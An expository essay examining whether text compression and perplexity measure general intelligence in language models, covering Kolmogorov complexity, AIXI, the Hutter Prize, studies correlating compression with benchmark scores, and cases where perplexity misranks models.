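In his 2023 talk "An Observation on Generalization" at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, used compression to explain why predicting unlabelled text or images should help a model with some other task. Statistical theory explains why a model trained on labelled examples should do well on new examples of the same kind, and Sutskever wanted a similar explanation for learning from unlabelled data.

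Sutskever proposed imagining two collections of data, X and Y, compressed together. Suppose, with invented figures, that an English encyclopedia and a French one compress to 100 megabytes each separately, but to 160 megabytes together. The 40 megabytes saved reflect what the two have in common, such as facts and names. A good enough compressor finds everything in X that helps compress Y. An ideal one would reach the Kolmogorov complexity of the combined data, and anyone who used it could be sure that, within a small margin, no other method would have made better use of X. Sutskever called this having low regret. In his account, training a large neural network approximates this ideal in practice, because training searches for parameters that make the network a good program for compressing the data.

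Sutskever's experimental example was iGPT, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next pixel of an image. As it got better at this, its internal representations became more useful for recognising objects, even though the model had trained without labels. Sutskever acknowledged that the theory didn't explain why the representations took a form that a very simple classifier could use.

The argument gives a reason to expect better compression to bring wider abilities, which supports the weak claim and, to some extent, the moderate one. How much wider the abilities become depends on what X and Y share. Even perfect compression of English may help a model little with a task whose structure barely appears in English text.

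### Would a compact lookup table be intelligent?

Another argument for compression is about the system's size. Maudlin's lookup table is a version of one that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block's machine stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block thought the machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence would belong to the people who compiled the list.

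The number of entries in a table of whole conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per character, so there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible texts of 1,000 characters. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a system that fits in a building and still converses well can't work by looking up whole conversations.

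In *A Non-Behavioural, Computational Extension to the Turing Test* (1998), David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed requiring a machine to pass the Turing test and also to have a compressed representation of the subject it is talking about. Block's table would fail the second requirement. Dowe and Hájek reasoned that finding a short description of varied material requires inductive learning, the ability to find general rules in particular cases, and that such learning is an important part of intelligence.

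Suppose someone compressed the table. If the machine has to unpack the whole table before looking up a reply, it still answers in the same way as before. If it computes each reply from compact rules, it works differently. For instance, a table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers has about 10²⁰ entries, while a few lines of code containing a method of addition can add any two numbers, including eleven-digit numbers that the table doesn't cover. But pocket calculators also use a method of addition, and people don't consider them intelligent.

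An extremely compact description can also be quite unlike knowledge. Hutter mentions that if simple laws and initial conditions determine everything in the universe, a program of a few kilobytes might reproduce enwik9 by simulating the universe and printing the part that contains the file. This could be the shortest possible description, but it would take an enormous amount of computation, and the program itself would contain no articles. Hutter notes that some people want any definition of intelligence to include time and memory, and his contest limits both.

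A programmer who understands a subject could write a short program that answers questions about it, and the program would meet Dowe and Hájek's requirement without having learned anything. Their requirement is therefore more useful as evidence of intelligence than as a definition of it. Meeting it rules out mass storage as an explanation of good answers, which makes those answers less probable in a system without general intelligence. But somebody else may have found the rules the system uses, or those rules may cover only one subject.

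### An ideal that nobody can compute

Critics object that Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff's mixture and AIXI are all impossible to compute, and that each depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, or "reference machine". For prediction, both objections have fairly good answers. A real compressor gives an upper limit on complexity, and the choice of language adds only a fixed number of bits, which matters less as texts get longer. Mahoney's *Generic Compression Benchmark* tests compressors under conditions close to Solomonoff's assumptions, using a million strings that random programs produced within a time limit.

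The reply fails for agents that act, because Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a badly chosen reference machine can ruin AIXI. One that they constructed gives a very high weight to environments where an agent that departs from some particular behaviour, such as doing nothing, never earns any reward again. AIXI then keeps doing nothing as long as this earns it some reward, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. A predictor avoids this trap because it sees what comes next whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter also showed that for any computable agent, however foolish, some reference machine gives it a score close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure. Restricting the choice to simple, natural machines seems reasonable, but there is no agreed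 definition of "natural".

### Prediction without a planner

In *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*, Bowery (2006) shared a passage in which Mahoney says Hutter proved that finding a rational agent's best behaviour is equivalent to compressing its observations. This leaves out half of AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, because Hutter names two ingredients of intelligence, compression and the maximization of utility (how well an outcome serves the agent's goals), and uses decision theory to turn predictions into actions.

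A chess program with only the rules can predict with certainty what the board will look like after any legal move, so it needs no bits to encode the result. But choosing a good move also requires search or experience, because with 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten moves.

A defender of Mahoney's test can reply that human text records what people did after thinking. Someone who predicts a grandmaster's moves well must have some grasp of why the grandmaster makes them, and a program can act by producing the moves it predicts. This is a good reply where the text contains plenty of skilled behaviour, but a weaker one where nobody has yet worked out what to do, because there are no records of success to predict. Even a perfect predictor of mediocre players would usually give a mediocre move when asked for one.

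### From the ideal to an actual score

Solomonoff's guarantee applies to every text, but it allows a fixed number of extra bits that can be too large for the guarantee to matter in practice. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits. For a text of a billion characters, the guarantee therefore allows the mixture to use up to about 1,120 more bits per character than Chinchilla, while storing the text uncompressed takes only eight bits per character.

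Experience with Mahoney's test also gives reason not to treat a particular score as a threshold for intelligence. In 1999 he noted that no compression program had reached 1.3 bits per character, the upper limit that human guessing experiments had established for English. In 2007, when a prize winner reached 1.319 on a 100-megabyte Wikipedia file, Baldrson's *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* announced that text compression was within 1% of the threshold for artificial intelligence. The 2009 winner reached 1.278 using less than a gigabyte of memory, but it could not hold a conversation. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human experiments used only letters and spaces, while the Wikipedia file includes much repetitive formatting. But if the threshold changes with the type of text, nobody can use it to recognise intelligence.

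In a 2007 mailing list post, Ben G accepted "awesome compression abilities" as a test for advanced general intelligence, but compared improving existing compressors step by step to trying to reach the moon with better pogo sticks. He expected extraordinary scores to require a different architecture. Neural networks, which are a different architecture, have since reached the top of Mahoney's benchmark, first on their own in NNCP and then combined with the older methods.

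The size of the file affects the ranking too. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, praises the way the contest prevents memorisation but objects that counting the model's size excludes modern AI. It calculates that a model one terabyte larger than its rival, which saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte, needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a compressor that faces this trade-off on a small scale. The compressor starts with a pre-trained network stored in 4.33 megabytes and keeps learning as it compresses. According to Tom's Hardware, a larger starting network improved prediction enough to reduce the compressed text to 99.17 megabytes, but took up so much space that the total was worse than with no starting network. *tufazip* calls compression of one file "a limited measure of intelligence".

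Some theory does apply to finite amounts of data. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, describes a result by Zakerinia and colleagues about models that learn several tasks together. The result limits how much worse the models can do on new examples than on their training examples. The limit depends on how few bits can encode the trained models, not on how many parameters they have. With a million training examples, 95% confidence and errors measured from 0 to 1, models that fit into 10,000 bits can do at most about 0.06 worse on new examples. For models that need a million bits, the limit is about 0.59, which is too loose to guarantee much. So compactness does support generalization, but the new examples have to come from the same tasks as the old ones, and general intelligence includes dealing with unfamiliar tasks.

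### What the saved bits are about

Most of the space a compressor saves on ordinary text has little to do with understanding. The table compares five programs on enwik9, using totals from Mahoney, Tom's Hardware and the Hutter Prize. The last column gives each program's saving as a share of the top program's saving.

| Program | Main method | Total size (MB) | Bits per character | Share of the leader's saving |
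|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Replaces repeated strings | 322.6 | 2.58 | 74% |
| ppmd | Counts which characters follow the last few | 184.0 | 1.47 | 90% |
| NNCP | Transformer that learns as it compresses | 107.3 | 0.86 | 98% |
| fx2-cmix-T | Hutter Prize record | 100.4 | 0.80 | 99% |
| cmix-neif 2.0 | Transformer and hand-built models | 89.4 | 0.71 | 100% |

Counting which characters tend to follow the previous ten or so achieves 90% of the best known reduction in file size. Any evidence of deeper understanding has to come from the other 10%, about three quarters of a bit per character, and even that includes a lot of names, dates and formatting. About a quarter of enwik9, the file used in the Hutter Prize contest, is tables, links and markup. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk on the contest, Fraser (2026) says nobody knows whether the winning systems are learning syntax, semantics or just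 formatting. He suspects that recent entries fit this file too closely, though he doesn't think PAQ8 had that problem.

Hutter replies that spelling mistakes and other noise affect every contestant equally. He says people also produced the tables, links and markup, so these are part of the human knowledge that a compressor should model. To show that understanding matters, he removes twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about HTML. A reader who knows no English can fill in a few by matching patterns, an English speaker can fill in more, and an expert on markup languages can fill in nearly all of them. One missing word is "two", which gives the number of types of character reference, and Hutter says that guessing it requires the concept of counting. But his reader can count the types in the list after the gap, while a compressor that works from left to right hasn't reached that list, so it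 must already know the number or make a lucky guess. Counting can help the compressor later, by letting it expect the list to end after the second item. The example shows that knowledge saves bits, but not many. If understanding raises the probability of "two" from 1/8 to 1/2, it saves two bits in a passage of more than 400 characters.

A related complaint is that most of the remaining bits encode the writer's choice of wording, whereas people remember the meaning and forget the wording. Mahoney replied in 2007 that a 100-character sentence carries 100 bits at one bit per character. If half of them encoded the wording, there would have to be 2⁵⁰ ways of expressing the same meaning, or about a thousand trillion. He asked whether anyone could think of such a sentence. Ten words with one synonym each give only 1,024 versions, so his argument is strong for short sentences. It is less convincing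 for longer texts, where a writer can also reorder the points and choose what to leave out.

These replies support using compression to compare systems, since a program that understands more should compress better, other things being equal. But they don't justify inferring the cause of a small improvement, because a program can save the same 0.01 bits per character by learning some chemistry or by handling Wikipedia's links better.

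### Stored skill and new situations

Chollet's objection would apply even to a compressor that captured every fact and rule in its data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he distinguishes a system's skills from the process that produces new ones. A compact program for a set of tasks is a product of that process. If the tasks change, the program may be useless, and its shortness doesn't show how quickly the system could write another.

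He also argues that the shortest description of past experience can prepare an agent badly for new situations. In his formal definition, a task requires a lot of generalization when the right behaviour differs greatly from the simplest behaviour that worked in training. If a robot has practised in a building where every door opens with a push, the shortest program that fits its experience is "push". A robot that also remembered where the hinges were, though this had never made any difference, would have a better chance with a door that opens the other way. An agent that expects unfamiliar situations therefore has reason to keep information that a perfect compressor of its past successes would discard.

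This applies most clearly to a finished model with fixed parameters, or to a compressor designed around one file. Hutter has a reasonable reply for systems that learn while they compress. Such a system has to predict each item before seeing it, so merely storing what it has seen earns a poor score. But the next paragraph of an encyclopedia is usually much like the last one, so a good score on enwik9 requires only modest adaptation. Hutter also points out that lossless compression keeps details that seem useless, so they can be reconsidered later. The robot's compressed record would still contain the hinges, provided the robot had recorded everything it saw and not just its successful actions.

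Results on Chollet's own puzzles provide a more direct reply. According to ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, Isaac Liao and colleagues' CompressARC solves about 20–34% of the puzzles in the first version with no earlier training or outside data. It therefore can't be relying on stored solutions. For each puzzle, it trains a new neural network to find a short description of the puzzle that includes a proposed answer. Here the search for a short description is a way to tackle an unfamiliar problem, though a limited one, since CompressARC solves about 4% of the puzzles in the harder second version.

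## Do models that compress better also perform better?

The theory gives some reason to expect models that compress text better to also do better at other tasks. The best-known test of this is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024). The models it tested are now several generations old, but researchers still use its method and argue about its result.

### Thirty models and twelve benchmarks

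Huang and colleagues tested 30 downloadable language models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. They collected text from June to October 2023 to reduce the risk that the models had trained on it. The text included 131 million characters of web pages from Common Crawl, 98 million characters of mainly Python code from GitHub, and 101 million characters of mathematics papers from arXiv. They calculated how many bits per character each model needed to compress the text, and gave every model 1,900 tokens of context so that models that could process longer passages had no advantage.

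They then tested the models on 12 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems. Five covered knowledge and common sense, three covered programming and four covered mathematics. The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.94. (A correlation of −1 would put every model on a falling straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) A model's average score typically differed by 2.8 percentage points from the score predicted by a straight line fitted to the results. A revised version of the paper adds Jamba-52B, which has a different architecture from most of the others, and reports a correlation of −0.93 and a typical difference of 3.1 points.

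In programming, Falcon-7b needed 0.393 bits per character and solved 8.5% of the problems on average, while Deepseek-coder-33b needed 0.225 bits and solved 52.0%. The difference averages about 2.6 percentage points for every 0.01 bits per character saved.

Twelve of the 30 models specialised in code or mathematics, and Huang and colleagues tested them only in their own field. The overall correlation therefore covers at most 18 models. All were base models, and all the benchmark questions were short. The researchers also left out poorly trained models because their scores would be mostly noise, so the result doesn't cover the stage when an ability first appears.

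The correlation also depends on how well the text suits the task. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. Even a slight mismatch weakened it somewhat. For MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. These results suggest that compression largely measures how well a model knows a particular kind of material, because the choice of text should matter little if compression measured a single general ability.

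Huang and colleagues left three of Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation because they suspected that these models had trained on some of the benchmark questions. They tested for this by checking the 20% of tokens in a question that a model considers least likely. If even those tokens have high probabilities, the model has probably seen the question before. Qwen-7b and Yi-6b compressed mathematics papers equally well, at 0.483 bits per character, but Qwen-7b scored 35.3% on the mathematics benchmarks and Yi-6b scored 28.0%. Including the Qwen models weakens the mathematics correlation from −0.95 to about −0.89 but leaves it strong, according to a calculation from the published scores.

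### A straight line or a curve?

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for newer programming models and at first found no clear relationship. They thought the benchmark scores were the problem. A base model may be able to solve a problem but answer in the wrong format, or write a placeholder such as "todo", leaving the marking software with nothing to grade. Other models had trained on question-and-answer material that raised their scores.

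To make the scores comparable, the researchers gave every model the same short extra training, called Format Annealing. It used 4,995 examples formatted like the benchmark questions. The examples came from public code that the models should already have seen, so they were meant to teach the format without adding knowledge. Training stopped once about 1% or fewer of a model's answers on a test set were empty. For StarCoder2-3B, the number of empty answers fell from 136 to 1.

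Xuyang and colleagues measured compression on 17 million characters of code in nine languages, from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024. They removed near-copies of older code, which often appear in new repositories. Their benchmarks required models to write, repair, explain and reason about programs. The correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the average score was −0.956.

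On such a curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. For example, if saving 0.05 bits per character raised a score from 10% to 15%, saving another 0.05 would raise it to 22.5%, and another to about 34%. A short stretch of the curve looks almost straight, and Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the 2024 study covered only such a stretch. A line and a curve that both fit the scores of existing models can give quite different forecasts for a model that compresses slightly better. The curve can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

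The evidence for the curve is weaker than it appears. Xuyang and colleagues report an error of 0.115 for a straight line and 0.057 for the curve, but the first figure seems to be in scores and the second in logarithms of scores, so the two aren't directly comparable. The curve also fitted individual tasks less well than it fitted their average, and it fitted the database language SQL poorly. Xuyang and colleagues acknowledge that the curve isn't accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability from its bits per character.

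### How well does loss predict task scores?

One way to predict how a large model will perform before paying to train it is to train small models, see how their task scores change as their loss falls, and extrapolate. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often this works by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

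The text used to measure loss could change which training data looked better. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, models trained on the RedPajama dataset did better at a given loss than models trained on the C4 dataset when loss was measured on C4 text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed. Small differences in test setup also mattered. Scores on a common-sense benchmark improved steadily in one study but went up and down in another, which offered fewer answer choices.

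These results are compatible with the strong correlation from 2024, because averaging smooths out irregular tasks. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that several studies have found averages over tasks more predictable than many individual scores. But an average can also hide a loss of breadth, which is a serious drawback when the question is whether an ability is general. If a model gains 5 points on eleven tasks and loses 10 on a twelfth, its average still rises by 3.75 points.

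In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied when loss is a good guide to performance. They used more than 6,000 saved copies of models from different stages of training, and compared models that differed in only one respect. Changing the training data substantially changed the relationship between loss on general text and loss on benchmark answers. Changing the model's size, tokenizer or architecture made little difference, even between Llama, a Transformer, and Mamba, which processes text differently. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore perform about equally well.

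However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured performance by the probability a model gave to the correct answer rather than by how many questions it got right. Mamba's loss on a set of difficult science questions followed the predicted curve, even though the model never did better than chance at choosing the answers. A model can thus learn to give correct answers a higher probability and still be unable to pick them out.

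Two of the researchers who reported the 39% figure have since taken a more favourable view. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assumes that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found some support for this in models with 14 to 600 million parameters. Improvements in loss carried over to benchmarks whether the models trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text from one collection. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that a lower loss sometimes went with worse later performance, even in models that differed in only one training setting.

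Loss is therefore most informative for comparing models trained on the same data. The models in the 2024 study were trained on different data, but their results still lay close to a line, possibly because most developers use broadly similar mixtures of web pages, code and papers.

### What does the correlation show about intelligence?

Huang and colleagues use the average score on twelve benchmarks as a stand-in for intelligence. These benchmarks are sets of short questions, which are a narrow range of environments by Legg and Hutter's standard. Chollet would require a test of how efficiently a model learns an unfamiliar skill, and none of the benchmarks was designed for that.

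Four of the benchmarks are also close to being prediction tests. On these, the software counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's answer, so a model that predicts text well has an advantage. This can't explain the whole result, because the correlation was also −0.95 on TriviaQA, where models had to write their own answers to factual questions.

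Another objection is that compression and benchmark scores may have a common cause. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability only because older children have larger feet and read better. Similarly, making a model larger and training it on more text could improve both its compression and its scores.

If model size alone explained the correlation between compression and performance, the correlation should disappear among models of the same size. The table compares the published correlations with ones calculated from the published results for models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. The mathematics figures exclude Qwen.

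| Area | All models | Models with 6–7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | −0.94 (19 models) | −0.81 (7 models) |
| Programming | −0.94 (28 models) | −0.96 (10 models) |
| Mathematics | −0.95 (19 models) | −0.94 (8 models) |

The correlation remains strong, so size can't be the only cause. The smaller groups are less reliable, and without one model, Mistral-7b, the knowledge correlation weakens to about −0.67. Training data is still a likely common cause. For instance, Deepseek-math-7b, which specialises in mathematics, compressed mathematics papers better than any other model of its size and had the highest mathematics score in that group.

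Someone who only wants to rank similar models can ignore the common cause, just as a teacher could roughly guess pupils' reading levels from their shoe sizes. It matters more when applying the relationship to a different kind of system. For example, NNCP comes close to Chinchilla's score on the Wikipedia file, but nobody would expect it to do nearly as well on exam questions.

People seem to be exceptions in the opposite direction, because they can do many things that the models in the 2024 study could not, but are apparently no better at predicting text. Those models needed between 0.53 and 0.65 bits per character for web pages, near the lower end of Shannon's range for human guessers. The comparison is rough because the texts and the amounts of context were different.

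The relationship can also fail in neural networks trained on other kinds of data. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes a model of electrical brain recordings whose loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 while its average task score fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. In models trained on chemical data, loss fell steadily with scale but task performance varied widely, according to *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026).

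For base language models, the correlation is good evidence for the weak claim that a better compression score indicates a more capable model. It supports the moderate claim much less, because every model in the 2024 study, from the weakest to the strongest, lay near the same line, and the data don't show where on that line general intelligence would begin.

### Measuring a model together with its tools

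People now often use language models with search engines, programming tools and software that checks their work. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a compression score for the whole system. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both know the task, and the receiver has a model and its tools. The sender transmits only the information that the receiver still needs to reconstruct the target. The system's score is the average length of this message, and a tool's value is measured by the number of bits it saves.

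When the receiver must recover the target exactly, the sender uses arithmetic coding. If any acceptable version will do, such as a story with the same events, the sender tries a fixed number of random seeds, which determine the model's random choices, and sends one that produces an acceptable result. Sending one of 32 seeds takes five bits. If none of them works, the sender encodes the exact target instead. The sender uses one more bit to indicate the method.

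| Target | Addition to the system | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed English text | Program that reverses text | 2.88 per byte | 0.74 per byte |
| Chess games | List of legal moves | 9.8 per move | 6.5 per move |
| Hidden parts of proteins | Related protein as a template | 201 per protein | 117 per protein |
| Proteins of the same family | Feedback from a checking program | 403 per protein | 28 per protein |
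| Answers to questions | Relevant documents | 24.5 per answer | 6.2 per answer |

More computation also shortened the messages. When the sender could try 64 summaries of a story instead of one, the average message fell from 292 to 128 bits, though most of the improvement came from the first eight summaries.

This measure can detect progress long before a system succeeds. A tool that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, saves 90 bits but hardly changes the success rate. In other cases, the bits add little to what the success rate already shows. In the fourth row of the table, feedback raised the success rate from 68% to 98%. Under the coding scheme, each success takes about six bits, so each failure must have taken roughly 1,250 bits on average for the overall average without feedback to reach 403. The 30 fewer failures per hundred proteins account for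 nearly all the bits saved.

It is also doubtful that the saved bits measure intelligence. Reversing text takes only a few lines of code, but it saved over two bits per byte. By comparison, the best and worst models in the 2024 study differed by less than 0.2 bits per character on every collection of text. A list of legal moves makes a player's next move easier to predict without showing which move is good. Qin and Zhang stress that their figures depend on the tools, the amount of computation and the standard for an acceptable result, and describe their experiments as small and exploratory. They compared versions of a system on one task at a time, so we still don't know whether systems with shorter messages perform better across many tasks.

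### Fresh text and fixed benchmarks

Defenders of compression scores reply that benchmarks are easy to game. A developer can train a model on a benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident, but compression can be measured on text written after the model was trained. Huang and colleagues cite a case in which adding multiple-choice questions to a model's training data raised its scores on multiple-choice benchmarks by more than 10 points but left its TriviaQA score unchanged. They also found that about 3 million characters of new text were enough for a stable result. Xuyang and colleagues say that keeping a collection of recent text up to date is simpler than constantly writing new benchmarks.

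This is a good argument for using compression to check benchmark scores. The Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression of new papers would predict, and that gap would have been a reason to investigate even without the separate test for exposure. But making a compression score harder to game doesn't show that it measures general intelligence.

Shortcuts can also raise scores on fresh text. A developer who expects a test on web pages can train on more web pages and less other material. A model that finished training last month also has an advantage over one that finished two years ago, because its training data covers more of the recent events and software that appear in new text.

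## When does a low perplexity mislead?

Perplexity is calculated from the average number of bits per token, and every token counts equally in that average. But the tokens of a proof are not equally important, because one wrong step can make the rest worthless. If a single token in a 1,000-token proof contains the decisive step, it has only a thousandth of the weight in the average, so two models can have nearly the same perplexity even if only one of them predicts that token well.

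| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 999 routine tokens | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the decisive token | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Bits for the routine tokens | 151.9 | 184.2 |
| Bits for the decisive token | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 158.5 | 184.4 |
| Perplexity | 1.116 | 1.136 |

Model A has the lower perplexity, but at the decisive point it would write the right token in only 1% of attempts, compared with 90% for model B. Encoding that token takes about 6.5 bits more with A than with B, but each routine token takes 0.032 bits fewer. A therefore has the lower perplexity on any proof with more than about 200 routine tokens.

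A model that predicts routine tokens better usually predicts difficult ones better too, which helps explain the strong correlation that Huang and colleagues found between compression and benchmark scores. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so a low score can mislead when a model has improved on the routine tokens but not on the difficult ones.

### A theorem about copying

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that for many Transformers there must be inputs where this happens. They studied a simple task in which a model receives a string of 0s and 1s, followed by a stop symbol, and has to reproduce the string exactly. They made four assumptions:

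- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, and its way of encoding the position of each token meets a mathematical condition (compactness) that most methods in common use satisfy.
- It always outputs the symbol it considers most probable.
- No probability falls below some tiny minimum, so a single mistake can't cost an infinite number of bits.
- There is an endless string of bits whose beginning the model can copy correctly at any length, and it gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2.

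The theorem is that, for any ε > 0, at every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model copies wrongly, even though the model's average log loss per bit on that string is at most log₂(1/(1 − γ)) + ε. If the model is completely certain of the original string (γ = 0), its perplexity on these other strings approaches 1, the best possible value, as they get longer.

The proof starts from a result by Pasten and colleagues that changing a small enough fraction of such a Transformer's input, while keeping the last symbol the same, hardly changes the output probabilities. Veličković and colleagues take a long string that the model copies correctly and flip one bit, which is only one ten-thousandth of a 10,000-bit string. The model gave each bit of the original a probability safely above 1/2, so that probability is still above 1/2 after the flip. The model therefore outputs the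 original string again, which is now wrong in one place. That mistake adds a limited number of bits to the total, so its effect on the average over a long string is negligible.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.999 to every bit except the flipped one, which gets 0.001. The altered string has a perplexity of about 1.008 at 1,000 bits and 1.002 at 10,000 bits. The original string, which the model copies perfectly, has a perplexity of 1.001.

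Veličković and colleagues looked for this effect in a small Transformer they had trained to copy, and in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They compared strings of zeros with strings of zeros ending in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the two perplexities moved closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

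The theorem doesn't show how common such failures are. Flipping each bit in turn gives 1,000 altered strings of 1,000 bits, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of that length. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model starts to fail, either. It compares one model's results on two inputs, so it doesn't show that the model with lower perplexity on a large collection of ordinary text is often the worse of two models. A reader can usually understand a page of ordinary text with one wrong token, so the result matters most for long inputs in which a single symbol can be decisive, such as computer code or lists of account numbers.

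### Confidence and accuracy

Perplexity can also rank models wrongly when there is only one answer to score and nothing to average away. Veličković and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions. It always gives the same probability c to the answer it prefers, and it is right in a fraction a of cases. Its average cost in bits is:

a × log₂(1/c) + (1 − a) × log₂(1/(1 − c))

The table applies this formula to four invented models.

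| Confidence (c) | Accuracy (a) | Bits per answer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 0.80 | 1.74 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.72 | 1.65 |
| 0.99 | 85% | 1.01 | 2.01 |

The model that is right 80% of the time has a lower perplexity than the one that is right 90% of the time, because the more accurate model is underconfident. The model in the last row is right 85% of the time but scores slightly worse than a coin toss, because each of its confident mistakes adds 6.6 bits to its total loss.

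Veličković and colleagues draw curves that each connect the combinations of confidence and accuracy with the same perplexity. The curve through the second row of the table passes through an accuracy of 76% at a confidence of 0.8, and 88% at 0.99. A model with either confidence level can therefore have a lower perplexity than the less confident model while giving more wrong answers.

A defender of perplexity can fairly reply that it is supposed to measure whether a model's probabilities are right, and a forecaster who is 99% sure should not be wrong 15% of the time. In this simple setting, perplexity would rank the models correctly if each model's confidence were adjusted to match its accuracy, without changing any of their answers. But this means perplexity is a reliable guide to accuracy only when a model's confidence is about right, which it may not be on unfamiliar material.

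Veličković and colleagues tested this with the parity task, in which a model must determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. They trained a small Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate copy on these longer strings had one of the worst perplexities because it was one of the most confident.

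This result comes from only one small model, on a task where Transformers are known to do poorly at new lengths. But perplexity was no longer a useful guide on unfamiliar material, which matters most when testing for general intelligence.

### Similar scores, different abilities

Models with the same loss can also differ in ability, and *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports three cases. Models that kept training after their loss had stopped improving tended to get better at other tasks. Models trained the standard way did better than models with the same loss that the researchers had deliberately trained to do badly on other tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. The paper suggests this happens because many parameter settings give the same loss, and standard training tends to find ones that are also useful for other tasks.

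The result for larger models may be compatible with the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that size made little difference once the training data and loss were the same. The two seem to conflict, but the 2022 differences were clearest when the loss was already close to its minimum, where it barely differs between models.

More recent examples come from shrinking models to run on cheaper hardware. Engineers store each parameter with fewer bits or delete some parameters, and they often check the result by measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) shrank Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks. The first four methods in the table reduce the bits per parameter, and the last two delete half of the parameters.

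| Method | Perplexity | Classifying text (average score) | Numerical questions (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Perplexity ranks the six methods correctly for text classification, but not for numerical questions. GPTQ has a lower perplexity than AWQ, yet scores 3.8 points lower on questions that require calculations from financial reports and tables. One possible reason is that GPTQ adjusts the parameters using sample text, which in this experiment came from Wikipedia, as did the text used to measure perplexity. The disagreement is limited to GPTQ, and perplexity correctly identifies the two methods that did serious damage.

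Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, found a much larger disagreement. They asked shrunken models to define 429 rare English words and to use them in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per parameter, perplexity rose by similar amounts, 44.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 47.6% for Granite-4.0-H-1B, but Qwen could define 3.6% fewer of the words than before and Granite 43.6% fewer. Granite still used the words in fluent sentences. For example, it wrote about taking a dirge through Europe, although it no longer recognised "dirge", a mournful song, as an English word.

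Two models from the Qwen2.5 family can be compared even more directly because they share a tokenizer. A shrunken model with 3 billion parameters and an intact one with 0.5 billion had nearly the same perplexity (15.38 and 15.29), but the shrunken model could define 47.1% of the words and the intact one 67.8%. Rare words are a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model can lose the ability to define many of them with little effect on its perplexity.

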